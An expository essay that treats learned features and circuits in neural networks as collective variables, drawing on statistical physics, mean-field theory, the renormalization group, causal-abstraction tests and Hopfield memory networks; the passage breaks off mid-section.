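# Learned features as collective variables for an effective theory of neural networks

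## Collective variables in physics, and features and circuits in networks

An effective theory predicts how a large system behaves from a small number of quantities. For example, engineers calculate the flow of water through a pipe from the water's pressure, density and velocity, without tracking individual molecules. Physicists call such quantities collective variables because each one summarizes many components. They call the complete description the microstate, which for water would list the position and velocity of every molecule.

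Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, also have microstates, since a large network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have found recognizable structure among these numbers, which they describe as features and circuits. Features are properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits are connected sets of features or components that carry out a computation. Some physicists and computer scientists now hope to build an effective theory of networks. Features and circuits are natural candidates for its collective variables, much as magnetization is for a magnet.

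### Averages and organization

Warren Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, sorted scientific problems by how many variables they have and how those variables are related. The motion of one ball on a billiard table is a problem of simplicity, which nineteenth-century mechanics could solve. With ten or fifteen balls, the same method takes too much work to be practical. With millions of balls the problem becomes easier again, because statistics can answer useful questions, such as how many balls hit a given stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. Each ball moves erratically, but the irregularities cancel in the average. Life insurers depend on the same cancellation, which lets them know the death rate well even though they cannot foresee any one customer's death.

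The method fails if the billiard balls start in a row parallel to one rail and all move along exactly parallel paths perpendicular to the row. They never hit one another, so a formula for the average collision rate gives the wrong answer, even though the number of balls is the same. Weaver used the term "organized complexity" for problems in which many variables depend on one another in a structured way. His examples included how an organism's genes express themselves in the adult, what determines the price of wheat, and how an organized group such as a labor union behaves. Of the last, he wrote that "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages." A trained network is also a case of organized complexity. Training adjusts each weight in relation to the others, and one can learn almost nothing about what the network can do from the plain average of a billion weights.

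In physics, too, parts arrange themselves, and knowing the laws that govern them isn't enough to work out how. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. Anderson's simplest illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out a tenth as often. A sugar molecule of some 40 atoms never does so at ordinary temperatures. The underlying laws treat left-handed and right-handed versions alike, yet each sugar molecule stays in one of them,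 which physicists call broken symmetry. This also creates a useful new variable, because handedness is a stable property of a sugar molecule, though it doesn't help predict what an ammonia molecule will do next.

### The mean-field law of a magnet

The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. Each site of a lattice has a spin of +1 or −1. Neighboring spins have lower energy when they agree, and heat disrupts this agreement. A hundred spins have 2^100 possible microstates, about 10^30. The collective variable is the magnetization m, the average of all the spins, which ranges from −1 to +1. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, derives a law for m that needs no other information about the spins.

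The derivation starts with one spin in a magnetic field h, measured in units that absorb the temperature. Statistical mechanics makes the probability of +1 proportional to e^h and the probability of −1 proportional to e^−h. The average value of the spin is then

(e^h − e^−h) / (e^h + e^−h) = tanh h,

a curve that rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field goes from strongly negative to strongly positive.

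A spin inside the magnet experiences the outside field plus a contribution K from each aligned neighbor, where K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. The neighbors fluctuate, which makes the exact problem hard. Mean-field theory ignores the fluctuations and replaces every neighbor by its average. Since all sites are alike, that average is m everywhere, and a spin with n neighbors sits in an effective field h + Knm. Putting this into the one-spin result gives m = tanh(h + Knm). The product Kn falls as the temperature rises, so one can write it as Tc/T, where Tc turns out to be the critical temperature. With no outside field, and in units where Tc = 1, the law becomes

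m = tanh(m/T).

The magnetization m appears on both sides of the equation m = tanh(m/T) because the alignment of the spins produces the field that keeps them aligned. Above T = 1, this alignment cannot sustain itself. Since tanh x < x for any positive x, tanh(m/T) < m/T < m for any positive m. No positive m therefore solves the equation, and by symmetry no negative m does either, so m = 0.

At T = 0.5 the equation is m = tanh(2m). Starting from a guess of 0.5 and feeding each result back in gives 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and eventually about 0.96, which means that roughly 98 of every 100 spins point the same way. The value −0.96 is also a solution, and a small stray field usually determines which of the two states a real magnet settles into. Zero still solves the equation, but it is not the equilibrium state. A system in equilibrium minimizes its free energy, which is its energy minus the temperature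 times its entropy, and the free energy per spin is about −0.35 at m = 0 and −0.51 at m = ±0.96. The magnitude of m shrinks as the temperature approaches its critical value (it is about 0.38 at T = 0.95) and falls continuously to zero at T = 1.

Mean-field theory replaces 2^N microstates with one number, the magnetization m, and one equation, but it loses some accuracy. It predicts that just below the critical temperature, m grows as the square root of the distance from that temperature. Experiments on fluids, where a difference in density corresponds to m, gave a power close to one third, and the exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model gives one eighth. Mean-field theory also wrongly predicts that a one-dimensional chain of spins will order above absolute zero. These errors arise because the theory neglects fluctuations. In two and three dimensions, magnetization is still the right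 variable but its law needs correction, so finding a variable and finding its law are separate tasks.

Pierre Weiss worked out the mean-field theory of magnets in 1907, and Lev Landau unified it with similar theories of other materials in 1937, as *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions* recounts. Landau's central concept was the order parameter, which is zero in the disordered phase and nonzero in the ordered one. Near the critical point, he wrote the free energy as a short series in the order parameter, m. For a uniform magnet with no outside field, the relevant terms are Cm² + Dm⁴, where D is positive and C is proportional to the temperature minus its critical value. When C is positive, the free energy is lowest at m = 0. When C is negative, it has two equal minima at m = ±√(−C/2D), and the magnet must settle in one of them. The argument depends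 only on the symmetry that the ordering breaks, not on what the material is made of.

The order parameter is not always an obvious average. In an antiferromagnet, neighboring spins prefer to point in opposite directions, so at low temperature the spins are almost perfectly ordered but their average is zero. Flipping the sign of every second spin before averaging reveals the order. In cases like this, the "something more" that Weaver asked for is an average weighted by the right pattern. Kadanoff notes that physicists have spent much effort and ingenuity on finding the order parameters of different materials.

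### Which details can be dropped

Mean-field theory assumes that one number is enough to describe each magnet. A later method, the renormalization group, shows which details can be left out and why. Its first step, coarse-graining, replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, describes how to do this with blocks of spins. For example, a square of 81 spins can be divided into nine blocks of nine, with each block replaced by a single spin that points the way its members point on average. The new lattice has nine spins, three times as far apart. Near the critical point, a model of the same form describes the new spins, but with different parameters. The distance t from the critical temperature becomes ℓ^y × t, where ℓ is the factor by which the spacing grew (here 3) and y is a number that the analysis has to determine.

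Around 1970 Kenneth Wilson turned this scheme into a full method of calculation. He kept track of every kind of interaction the spins might have and repeated the step indefinitely. Interactions with positive y, called relevant, grow at each step, while those with negative y, called irrelevant, shrink. At ℓ = 3, a quantity with y = 1 becomes 27 times larger after three rounds of blocking, and one with y = −1 shrinks to 1/27 of its original size. Marginal interactions, with y = 0, are rare. In a magnet, the temperature's distance from its critical value and the external magnetic field are relevant. Most other details of the interactions fade, so systems as different as a magnet with a single preferred axis and a fluid at the critical point between liquid and vapor show identical critical behavior. Physicists put such systems in the same universality class.

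Blocking also destroys information. Kadanoff warns that one can hardly hope to infer the microscopic interactions from large-scale measurements, because many different microscopic systems produce the same large-scale behavior. This loss does not harm prediction. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe good coarse-grained variables as ones that screen off the microscopic details, meaning that once someone knows the variables, learning the details does not improve the prediction. They contrast fluid dynamics, which needs only bulk quantities, with molecular dynamics, which has to follow each particle.

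### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. The weights θ are adjustable numbers. The network consists of many small units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector that is the input to the next.

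Training sets the weights. A loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on its training data, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η controls the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and output wx, and is trained on one example with x = 2 and a desired output of 6. The loss is ½(wx − 6)². At w = 1 the output is 2 and the gradient is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step brings the output to 4.56, and further steps move w toward 3. Training a large network applies the same kind of rule to billions of weights at once.

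Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Physicists use collective variables partly because nobody can follow the molecules of a gas, whereas the difficulty with networks is that even a complete record explains very little.

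Edges in images are a simple example of a feature, and networks trained on photographs commonly develop units that respond to them. Suppose a unit weights the brightness of a patch on the left by +1 and one on the right by −1. Brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1 produce an activation of 0.8, and two equally bright patches produce zero. The activation tracks a boundary from light to dark at that spot in the image.

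Many features do not line up with any single unit, so researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. The feature's value is the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. For example, a layer with activations (3, 4) and a feature direction (0.6, 0.8) has a feature value of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Magnetization is calculated similarly, as the dot product of the list of spins with a list of ones, divided by the number of spins N. For an antiferromagnet, the list of ones is replaced by one that alternates between +1 and −1. The value of a feature and the order parameter of a magnet are therefore both projections of a microstate onto a reference pattern. The magnet also has a law for the value of its projection, which features mostly lack. Simon and colleagues describe the study of mechanisms inside networks as still largely qualitative, with few compact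 governing laws.

Induction heads give a simple example of a circuit. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appeared early in a text and "Ada" has just appeared again. A head in an early layer has marked each position with the word before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked "Ada". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches the current word against these marks and copies "Lovelace" forward, which raises its probability as the next word. Together, the two heads continue any repeated sequence, whatever words it contains.

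Features and circuits are working notions, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the field's open problems. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the data and for the part of the network that represents it. The number of features also depends on the tool used to find them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With a smaller dictionary, it may find one feature for "scientist", and with a larger one, separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to a change of resolution in the renormalization group. The comparison is apt but limited, because a physicist grouping spins into blocks knows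 from the lattice which spins are neighbors, while nobody has yet established what counts as near or far among the parts of a network.

### A theory of training and a theory of computation

The idea that features and circuits are collective variables can refer to either of two theories, and they have different microstates.

In a theory of training, the microstate is the set of weights, gradient descent gives the equation of motion, and time is measured in training steps. The amount of data and the learning rate are control parameters, set from outside like the temperature of a magnet in an experiment. A collective variable would be a number computed from the weights, such as a measure of how far an induction circuit has formed. In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether laws exist that predict the course of training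 in a space of far fewer dimensions than the weights have. If they do, engineers could predict, compare and control training runs in that smaller space.

A theory of computation describes a network after training, when its weights are fixed. Its microstate is the set of activations during one computation. This state changes from layer to layer and, in a language model, from word to word, with the prompt as the outside influence. The collective variables are the feature values, and a law would relate the current features to the features that follow in a later layer, and finally to the answer.

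A theory of training and a theory of how trained networks work could each succeed without the other. A law of training might predict when a model acquires a skill but not how it will answer a particular question, and a complete map of a finished model's features might predict its answers without explaining why those features formed. Simon and colleagues make a similar distinction, comparing the theory of training to physics and the study of mechanisms in trained networks to biology. Some quantities could belong to both theories. For example, the strength of an induction circuit changes during training and affects how readily the finished network continues a repeated phrase.

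The strongest form of the proposal is that some set of features, much smaller than the microstate, is enough to predict a chosen behavior within a stated error, and that everything outside the set can be ignored with a guarantee. Greenspan and colleagues define the guarantee for a measurable behavior X and a tolerance ε. Given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the discarded details may change X by more than ε. This is a much stronger requirement than a good average fit. A summary could predict a model's behavior on thousands of test prompts and fail on the one prompt that triggers something dangerous, and the bound is meant to exclude that case. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is more achievable. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics, and they accept that the reduced set of features may be large.

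Magnets provide only limited support for such a strong claim. Their spins are interchangeable and interact by the same rule, whereas training gives each weight its own value and, as Krakauer and colleagues stress, brings in structure from a complicated environment. Anderson placed such information-bearing order, with DNA as the obvious example, a step beyond the simple broken symmetry of crystals. He doubted that the theory of simple many-body systems had any useful parallel in truly complex biological and cultural systems. The proposal therefore needs evidence from networks themselves, with each variable put through tests of closure, intervention and invariance.

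A successful theory of training would let someone take a few measurements early in a run and forecast when a circuit will form, or how much sooner it would form with twice the data, without doing the second run. A successful theory of computation would let an auditor predict how a model will respond to untried prompts and bound how much the unexamined parts of the model could contribute. Both theories would leave many details unpredicted. At T = 0.5, the magnet's law predicts that about two in every hundred spins point the wrong way, but not which ones. A comparable theory of a chatbot might predict how often it refuses a certain kind of request, but not the wording of each refusal.

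## What a collective variable must do: closure, intervention and invariance

Numbers computed from a network's weights or activations are useful as collective variables if they pass three tests. Closure requires that the variables' current values, together with any outside inputs, determine how the variables change next. Intervention requires that forcing a variable to a new value has the effect the theory predicts. Invariance requires that the law governing a variable stays the same when details that should not matter change, such as the random initial weights.

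### Closure in a network with two weights

Wang and colleagues illustrate closure with a network that has only two weights, a and w, and whose output is their product, u = aw. The desired output is 2, and the loss is ½(u − 2)². If training takes very small steps, gradient descent becomes a pair of equations for the rates at which the weights change:

da/dt = −(u − 2)w and dw/dt = −(u − 2)a.

By the product rule, the output changes at the rate

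du/dt = −(u − 2)(a² + w²).

Suppose network A has weights (a, w) = (1, 1) and network B has weights (2, ½). Both output 1, so both are equally far from the target. But a² + w² is 2 in A and 4.25 in B, so A's output starts to rise at a rate of 2 and B's at 4.25. The output alone doesn't determine how fast it will change, so it is not a closed variable.

The missing information is the quantity K = a² + w², which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. Wang and colleagues call it the learning operator. It changes at a rate that depends only on the output, so the two equations

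du/dt = −K(u − 2) and dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)

form a closed system. Unfortunately, this system has two variables and so did the original network. Closure alone doesn't make a theory any simpler than the full description.

The two equations also keep K² − 4u² constant during training. This constant is 0 for A and about 14 for B. When both outputs reach 2, K is 4 in A and about 5.5 in B, so the networks still differ internally. For networks that start with equal positive weights, as A does, the constant is 0 and K stays equal to 2u. Within that family, the output is a closed variable with the law du/dt = 2u(2 − u). Whether a variable is closed therefore depends on which starting states the theory has to cover.

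Wang and colleagues prove that a summary is closed exactly when all microstates with the same summary value give it the same rate of change. One pair like A and B is therefore enough to show that a summary is not closed, but proving closure requires an argument that covers every pair of microstates with the same summary value.

### From 720 weights to 15 averages

A larger example achieves closure with far fewer variables. The network takes a single number x and has 240 hidden neurons:

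f(x) = (1/240) Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Each neuron has an input weight w, an output weight a and a constant b, so the network has 720 adjustable numbers. The training data are three examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0.65, −0.35 and 0.55.

A neuron is on for an example if wx + b is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues group together the neurons that are on for the same examples, and their network has three such groups. All the neurons in a group follow the same training rule:

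da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa.

The numbers p and q depend on the network's current errors and are the same for the whole group. The product aw changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + q(wb), so the rate of change of its group average depends on two new averages, those of a² + w² and wb. Working out their rates brings in the averages of ab and a² + b², and no others. The averages of aw and ab determine the network's outputs on the three examples, and therefore its errors, which set p and q. Five averages for each of three groups make a closed system of 15 variables.

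To check this, Wang and colleagues solved the 720 original equations and the 15 reduced ones separately, from matching starting points. The outputs differed by about 10⁻¹³, roughly the computer's rounding error. They also tried a common approximation that holds the learning operator at its initial value. Its error grew during training because the real operator was changing.

The 15 equations are the same however many neurons the network has. At 1,920 neurons, the 15 averages replace 5,760 weights. In runs with 60 to 1,920 neurons, the outputs came closer to a single predicted curve as the networks grew. The gap shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons, as expected for averages of independent quantities.

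The reduction is exact only while no neuron turns on or off for any of the three examples, and the test covered a short stretch of training in which none did. A neuron that switches moves to another group, and we cannot tell from the averages which neurons are about to switch. The derivation also relies on the simple shape of the function max(0, ·). Wang and colleagues do not claim an exact reduction for smooth alternatives such as GELU, which many language models use.

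More realistic networks will probably allow only approximate closure, and then errors build up. Suppose a reduced description starts with an error δ and its law gives rates that are wrong by at most ε. After a time T, the error is at most

e^(LT) × (δ + Tε),

where L measures how sharply the rates depend on the state. With L = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the bound is about 0.05 at T = 1 but about 9 at T = 5. The actual error may be much smaller, but nearly closed variables come with a useful guarantee only over short periods.

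### How many variables exact prediction needs

The 15 averages determine the network's outputs only at −1, 0 and 1, so two networks with the same averages can have different outputs at 0.5. Predicting the output for every possible input requires many more variables, and Wang and colleagues calculate how many.

The graph of this network's output is a line that bends wherever a neuron turns on. If all m neurons have positive input weights and each changes the slope at a different point, each neuron's contribution is determined by the position of its bend (−b/w) and the change in slope there (aw/m). Each neuron has three parameters, but one is redundant, since doubling w and b while halving a leaves the output unchanged. The function can therefore change in 2m independent ways.

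A summary made of r numbers can change in at most r independent ways. If r is less than 2m, some small change to the weights alters the network's output on some input but leaves the summary unchanged, so the summary cannot predict the output exactly. Since there are 3m weights, an exact summary needs at least two thirds as many variables as the network has weights. For the network with 240 neurons, that is at least 480 variables for 720 weights. This bound applies to smooth summaries that predict every output exactly, and it does not determine how many variables an approximate prediction would need.

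The same kind of network thus allows a 48-fold reduction for questions about three training examples, but at most a 1.5-fold reduction for questions about every input. A claim that a set of features forms an effective theory means little unless it specifies which behavior the features should predict and how accurately.

### Intervention and causal abstraction

Closed variables can predict an undisturbed network without being part of how it works. In an experiment in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), an auditor watches a network process pictures of three handwritten digits. In every picture, a digit's ink is red exactly when the digit is large. However many observations of this kind the auditor collects, any causal model inferred from them will be wrong about at least 36% of interventions on some network that fits them all.

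Researchers can go beyond observation, because they can overwrite any activation in the middle of a computation and let the network continue. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this to define when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. Let τ be a map that summarizes the network's activations as values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

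τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i).

In other words, intervening and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing and then intervening.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example, slightly simplified here. Given two pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. For 1, 1, 0, 0 the answer is yes, and for 1, 1, 0, 1 it is no. The proposed algorithm computes two variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and outputs yes if they are equal.

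The network has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The network outputs |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, where 0 means yes. Units h₁ and h₂ are equal when and only when the first pair matches, so together they determine B₁. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ together determine B₂, and no single unit represents a match.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only h₄ is active, so the output is 1 and the answer is no. Now suppose a researcher overwrites h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first pair were 1, 0. The output becomes |1 − 1| = 0, and the answer changes to yes. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to switch B₁ from "match" to "differ". B₂ is also "differ", so the algorithm answers yes as well. Copying the values for the pair 0, 1 instead would set h₁ and h₂ to 0 and 1, and the answer would still be yes, so either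 set of activations can stand for "differ".

The output of the two-weight network fails this kind of test. A researcher could set it to 1 by choosing the weights (1, 1) or (2, ½), and the network would train at a different speed in each case. In both theories, microstates with the same value of a good collective variable must be interchangeable.

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of units. For example, two units may hold two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so that the inputs 1 and 0 appear as 0.94 and −0.34. Neither unit equals either input, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation under which interventions on the network match those on a proposed algorithm. To score the match, researchers take the part of the activations that represents a variable on one input and copy it into the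 network's computation on another. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of these trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### When the map does the work

The general definition of causal abstraction does not limit the map to rotations, which is a problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some setting of each layer can produce any given output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

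The theorem holds because activations that differ for every input contain all the information about the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variable from them. After an intervention on that variable, the map can output whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. The intervention therefore succeeds even if the network never calculated the variable.

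In experiments with Pythia, a family of small language models, the models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With rotations, it came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues conclude that intervention tests are uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information, and that nobody has a principled way to choose one.

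Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map is contrived, because the map gives control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs not used to find the map. If a child uses the matching algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task.

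An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, where its accuracy was low. The map apparently relied on facts about particular names. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good way to catch contrived maps, although someone must judge which inputs are new enough.

Another remedy, restricting the map to linear functions, is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one unit that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

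Suppose this unit is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the direction controlling the verb is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A sentence about a man has the state (−2, −1), and one about a woman has (2, −1). A linear map can rewrite each state as the average of its two numbers and half their difference, which gives −1.5 and −0.5 for the man and 0.5 and 1.5 for the woman. If a researcher replaces the man's average with the woman's and keeps the man's half-difference, the state becomes (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The intervention makes it look as though gender controls the verb, although gender does not affect the verb when the model runs normally.

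Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They also found parasite features in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. It is unclear how often interventions mislead in practice. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is.

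Despite these problems, intervention tests appear to be better than the alternatives. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations, using ten simulated systems, each with a known correct high-level explanation, and altered versions in which the explanation was wrong. Only scores based on interventions reliably told the right explanations from the wrong ones, and only when the tests also disturbed the variables that the explanation left out. Leaving a variable out implies that it doesn't matter, so a researcher should check that disturbing it has no effect. The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want for features has the same form, since it limits how much the discarded details can change a behavior.

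### Invariance and certification

A variable can pass the tests of closure and intervention in one network and still depend on incidental details of that network. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) examines this problem for variables that machine learning finds in magnets and glasses. The paper treats neural networks as tools for studying these materials, so applying its standard to features inside networks is a further step.

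Freeborn distinguishes effective variables from proxies. An effective variable follows a law that holds under every change the relevant physical theory treats as irrelevant. A proxy predicts well in the observed cases, but its law fails under at least one of these changes. For example, an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will fail on a wolf indoors. The value of an effective variable can still change. Magnetization varies with temperature, but its role in the theory of the magnet stays the same.

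Freeborn calls a variable certified when there is good reason to think its law holds across the whole range of irrelevant changes. Scientists have to specify this range independently of the variable's successes. Otherwise they could explain away every failure by declaring afterwards that the change was relevant.

Freeborn's example of success is a learned coarse-graining of the two-dimensional Ising magnet. Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a neural network to compress a small block of spins into a single variable that retained as much information as possible about distant spins. They left a buffer of spins between the block and the distant region so that the network could not succeed by recording short-range details. The network learned majority rule, the blocking step that Kadanoff described, although nobody had given it that rule or the magnet's energy function.

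Repeating the learned step many times gave an estimate of the critical exponent ν, which describes how the distance over which spins are correlated grows near the critical temperature:

correlation length ∝ |T − Tc|^(−ν).

The estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact value is 1, so the correlation length doubles when the distance from the critical temperature halves.

An estimate with a 15% error from one model would be weak evidence on its own. Freeborn certifies the variable by combining this estimate with two other arguments. First, the renormalization group determines in advance which changes are irrelevant. Small changes to the shape of the lattice or to the interactions should not matter, while changing the number of dimensions or the symmetry can. Second, Gordon and colleagues showed mathematically that this way of training favors the quantities whose correlations extend furthest, which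 govern large-scale behavior.

The same method worked on a less obvious case, a lattice covered by tiles that each occupy two neighboring sites. The large-scale theory of this system uses a smooth height field that is not visible in the tiles. The method recovered the field and estimated one of its characteristic exponents as 1.00037; the theoretical value is 1. The argument for certification would therefore hold even if nobody had recognized majority rule in the network's output.

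Softness, a variable for liquids that are turning into glass, has not reached this standard. As such a liquid cools, its particles mostly stay in place, but small groups suddenly rearrange. Cubuk and colleagues described each particle's surroundings by a list of numbers F and trained a classifier to separate particles that were about to rearrange from those that were not. Softness is the classifier's score,

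S = w · F − b,

where the weights w and the threshold b come from training. In simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of rearranging have positive softness. Softness also appears to determine the energy barrier that a particle has to overcome, and the barrier changes roughly in a straight line with S.

Freeborn mainly objects that no accepted theory determines where this relationship should hold. Physicists disagree about what causes the glass transition, and in some theories local structure has no controlling role. So we don't know which differences in material, density or preparation should be irrelevant, and testing softness on more liquids would not settle that. Swain, Ridout and Nemenman give another reason to doubt the method. They applied it to a model whose true energy barrier they knew. With realistic amounts of data, it predicted rearrangements accurately but consistently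 underestimated the barrier. Freeborn calls softness "uncertified, not refuted" because none of this shows that an irrelevant change would break its law.

Like softness, a linear feature in a language model is a weighted sum that predicts some behavior, and there is no established theory of universality classes for networks either. Freeborn describes an approach for softness that doesn't require one. Researchers would state in advance which changes should preserve the law, derive a new prediction from that and test it. For instance, they might predict that a change in density shifts the softness of the particles but leaves the relation between softness and the energy barrier intact.

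Similarly, before testing a feature that seems to control whether a chatbot refuses a request, interpretability researchers could state that its law should survive rewording the request and retraining the model from a different random start, but might change with different training data. A failure after such retraining would then count against the feature. The 15 averages of Wang and colleagues meet a narrow version of this standard. Their derivation shows in advance that the number of neurons should not matter as long as none switches on or off, and runs with 60 to 1,920 neurons matched this prediction.

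## Solvable networks whose variables are stored patterns or a known target

Like the 15 averages of Wang and colleagues, the variables in three older models form a closed system, but unlike those averages, they represent things the network has learned. In Hopfield's memory network, they measure how closely the current activations match each stored memory, so the model is a theory of computation. The other two models are theories of training. In one, the variables measure how closely a network's hidden units match those of a second network that it is learning to imitate. In the other, they measure how much a network has learned of each regularity in its data.

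### Memories as order parameters

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked how a collection of simple neurons could retrieve a whole memory from part of it. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should retrieve the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from the misspelled "Vannier, (1941)".

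In the notation physicists now use, the network has N neurons, each connected to all the others, and neuron i has the state Sᵢ = +1 if it is firing and −1 if it is silent. A memory, or pattern, is a list of N such values, ξᵢ. To store several patterns, Hopfield set the weight between neurons i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the patterns. The weight is positive if the two neurons agree in most of the patterns. After that the weights stay fixed. Neurons update at random times, and each one adds up its weighted inputs and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. No switch can raise the network's energy, which has the same form as the energy of an Ising magnet, so the network eventually settles into a stable state.

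The collective variable is the overlap between the current state and a stored pattern,

m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢSᵢ,

where the sum now runs over the neurons. If 900 of 1,000 neurons agree with the pattern, the overlap is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. An unrelated state typically has an overlap of about 0.03 in size. Magnetization is the special case in which the pattern consists entirely of +1s.

The storage rule makes these variables close. Substituting it into a neuron's total input gives

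hᵢ = Σ (value of the pattern at neuron i) × (overlap with that pattern),

with one term for each pattern. The other neurons affect neuron i only through the overlaps. In a large network with a few stored patterns, the current overlaps therefore determine how the overlaps change next.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, studied the network at a temperature T, which makes neurons sometimes disobey their inputs. As in the magnet, a neuron with input h has the average state tanh(h/T). Suppose only one pattern has a sizable overlap, m. Neuron i then receives the input ξᵢm, and its average state is

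tanh(ξᵢm/T) = ξᵢ tanh(m/T),

because ξᵢ is either +1 or −1 and changing the sign of tanh's input changes the sign of its output. Multiplying by ξᵢ and averaging over all neurons gives m = tanh(m/T), the mean-field law of the magnet. The network therefore cannot recall anything above T = 1, and below that the overlap equals the magnetization at the same temperature.

A magnet has two ordered states, whereas a network with p stored patterns has 2p, one for each pattern and one for its mirror image. The starting state determines which one the network reaches. Hopfield tested this with 30 neurons and five patterns. When he changed up to five neurons of a stored pattern, the network returned to the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With 12 changed, it did so only about 20% of the time.

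Hopfield also wanted properties that would survive changes to the details of the model, which is the test of invariance. When he replaced every weight by its sign, the memory lost some capacity but still worked. In a network of 100 neurons, nine patterns stored this way had about as many errors as 12 stored with the full weights.

### Overloading and false memories

In Hopfield's simulations, a network of N neurons could store about 0.15N patterns before recall became badly unreliable. Amit and colleagues explained this limit by letting the number of patterns, p, grow in proportion to the number of neurons, as p = αN.

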